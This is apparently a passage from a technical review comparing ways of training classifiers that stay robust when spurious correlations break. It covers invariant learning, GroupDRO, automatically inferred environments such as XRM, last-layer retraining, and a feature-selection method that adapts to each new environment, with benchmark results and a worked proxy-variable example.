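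Part of the advantage of recorded domains on DomainNet may also come from sampling. DomainBed's code draws the same number of images from each environment it receives, so using recorded domains changes the mix of training images as well as enabling the penalty. The ERM network, by contrast, trained on the pooled mix.

Evidence since 2021 has not overturned the DomainBed finding, but it suggests that invariant learning is worth trying when the spurious correlation is likely to break. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which predictors restricted to causal features, or trained for invariance, often failed to beat ERM. It also cites a 2025 argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ERM because their test shifts leave the spurious correlations intact. Results differ in experiments that deliberately break the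 correlation. Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM beat ERM on reversed shortcuts in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Bell and colleagues found that GroupDRO, reweighting and resampling, all using hand-labelled groups, were consistently good across their benchmarks.

### Generated environments and pretrained models

Few experiments compare generated environments directly with hand-labelled ones, and the outcome depends on whether the dataset already contains the rare combinations of class and spurious feature. Roder and Schweighofer removed every bird on a mismatched background from Waterbirds. GroupDRO then scored 27.6%, because it had no such examples to upweight and more labelling could not have supplied them, while swapping backgrounds gave about 92%.

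The results conflict when the mismatched birds are present. Background swapping still beat every method that Roder and Schweighofer compared it with, but Yadav and colleagues found that generated backgrounds alone did slightly worse than GroupDRO on the original photographs. The strength of the hand-labelled baseline seems to explain the conflict, since GroupDRO scored 82.2% in the first comparison and 91.6% in the second.

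Matymov and colleagues' adaptive method matched IRM with well-chosen manual environments on Colored MNIST, but people had specified which feature the method could vary.

In two 2026 studies, a large pretrained language model proposed groups and a smaller predictor learned from them. These groups matched hand-labelled ones in Ravuru and Srivastava's test on CivilComments, and did slightly better than experts' chemical families in the crystal experiments by Jang and colleagues. Asking a large model to do the whole task worked less well. In one of the two studies, Qwen3-VL scored about 12 points below GroupDRO on the worst group of Waterbirds.

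### Shifts that nobody annotated

The strongest argument for inferring environments is that people overlook shortcuts, but the usual benchmarks can't test this argument. Pezeshki and colleagues report worst-group accuracy over the human-defined groups, whichever environments the network trained on. This favours the human annotations, because GroupDRO with those annotations trains on exactly the groups used to score it. A method also gets no credit for removing a shortcut the annotators didn't list. For example, XRM's split of CIFAR-10 suggested that blue skies were a shortcut for recognising planes, but the dataset has no groups for measuring any improvement.

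DomainBed comes closer, because the test domain is new to every method. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy on the hardest domain was 46.7% for ERM, 49.3% for CORAL with recorded domains and 49.4% for CORAL with domains inferred by XRM. The inferred domains did better than the recorded ones on three of the five datasets, by about a percentage point or less each time.

The PACS results also show that useful environments need not resemble hand-labelled ones. Pezeshki and colleagues trained XRM on art, cartoons and sketches and measured how closely its split matched these domains, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The score was 0.37 for houses, where XRM put nearly all the art in one environment and all the sketches in the other. It was 0.13 for people, and 0 for dogs because XRM put every dog in the same environment.

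Accuracy on the hardest PACS domain was 77.3% with XRM and 77.7% with the recorded domains. Random environments gave 71.6%, slightly below ERM's 72.6%, so how the data is split must matter. XRM seems to have found a different split that works about as well. These results don't show that XRM's split removes shortcuts that the recorded domains leave in place.

Experiments with two known shortcuts give some reason for doubt. On UrbanCars, EIIL dealt with one shortcut but left the network vulnerable to the other. A direct test of the argument would withhold the labels for one shortcut from the hand-labelled method, then score every method on the groups where that shortcut fails.

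### Costs and last-layer retraining

Inferring environments with XRM takes about as much computing time as an ordinary ERM run. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten settings for XRM and ten for the final network, so the total computing time was roughly double that of tuning the final network alone. On Waterbirds, quite different learning rates and penalties on the weights gave nearly the same final accuracy. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which generates several environments for each batch, needs more computation, though these can run in parallel.

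The realistic alternative to inferring environments is often to label a small sample, which is much less work than labelling every image in a dataset such as CelebA, which has 200,000. Pezeshki and colleagues themselves point out that retraining only a network's last layer on a small dataset with human-annotated environments is enough to bring the network close to the best known worst-group accuracy.

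Deep feature reweighting begins with ordinary ERM training on the pooled data. It then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small set in which all the groups are equally common. This works if the network has already learned to recognise the bird but its last layer gives the background too much weight. Matymov and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 91.2%, compared with 88.1% for XRM and 87.8% for their own method.

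Automatic feature reweighting, a variant that needs group labels only for tuning, retrains the last layer with more weight on the samples the first network got wrong. In the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, it beat XRM on Waterbirds (90.4% against 88.1%) and MNLI (73.4% against 72.1%) but did worse on CelebA (82.0% against 89.1%) and CivilComments (68.7% against 72.2%). XRM used no group labels, and its average across the four datasets was 1.8 points higher.

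Last-layer retraining can only reweight features that the earlier layers compute, and its small labelled set must contain every combination, which is why it did so badly when Roder and Schweighofer removed the mismatched birds. In the published results that Bell and colleagues examined, deep feature reweighting came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++. K is −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation is probably not what makes that dataset hard, and correcting for it would help little.

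If the shortcut is known and a few hundred examples are easy to label, few methods need fewer resources than last-layer retraining. But it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to label, which is the situation XRM addresses.

### When a spurious feature is worth using

All these comparisons assume that a network should ignore the spurious feature. Zuo and Wang argue that this can be the wrong aim when some causes of the label are missing from the data. A spurious feature may then be a proxy for a missing cause. In medicine, for example, a laboratory measurement can stand in for a physiological state that nobody observes directly.

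Their example has a label Y with two causes, C₁ and C₂, but the data contain only C₂ and a proxy X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂ itself. With the proxy as well, it is 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. The table gives the mean squared error of these two rules, worked out from the equations, when conditions change after training.

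| Test condition | C₂ alone | C₂ and the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the hidden cause C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Proxy gains extra noise with variance 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Dropping the proxy helps only under the last kind of shift, and only when the extra noise has a variance above 2. Under the shift in the hidden cause, the predictor that uses only a true cause has more than twice the error of the one that keeps the proxy. An invariant learner would not find a good predictor here either, because when the mean of C₁ varies between environments, no subset of the observed features has a stable relation to the label. Part of the change in C₁ always remains unexplained.

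Zuo and Wang therefore choose the features separately for each new environment. Their method uses the pooled data to fit one predictor for every candidate subset of features. It then uses the recorded training environments to learn a rule that selects a subset according to statistics of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. At test time it needs a batch of inputs from the new environment but no labels.

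On hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with weather measurements as features and each day as an environment, the new method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares on all the features. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features with a stable relation to the label, rejected every feature and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible model that adjusts every coefficient to the day had the lowest error, 30.4. On census data, with states as environments and income as the label, the new method's error was only 0.4% below that of least squares.

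These are regressions on tabular data, and the gains are modest. The argument still helps explain why ERM is hard to beat on benchmarks where the proxies remain predictive after the shift. It applies less to Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label and the background adds information only when the bird is hard to see.

Unlabelled inputs can't always show whether a proxy still works. The proxy becomes more informative if C₁ becomes more variable, but less informative if the proxy's own noise grows by the same amount. Both changes give the inputs the same distribution, so no rule based on the inputs alone can choose correctly in both cases.

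The method also depends on recorded environments, some of which must disrupt the proxy. Environments from EIIL or XRM would be poor substitutes, because both methods use the labels to divide the data into samples the model got right and samples it got wrong. A new day or a new state would not correspond to either group, so a rule learned from those groups could not be applied to it. For adapting to new conditions, a record of when and where each sample was collected is more useful than a split by errors.
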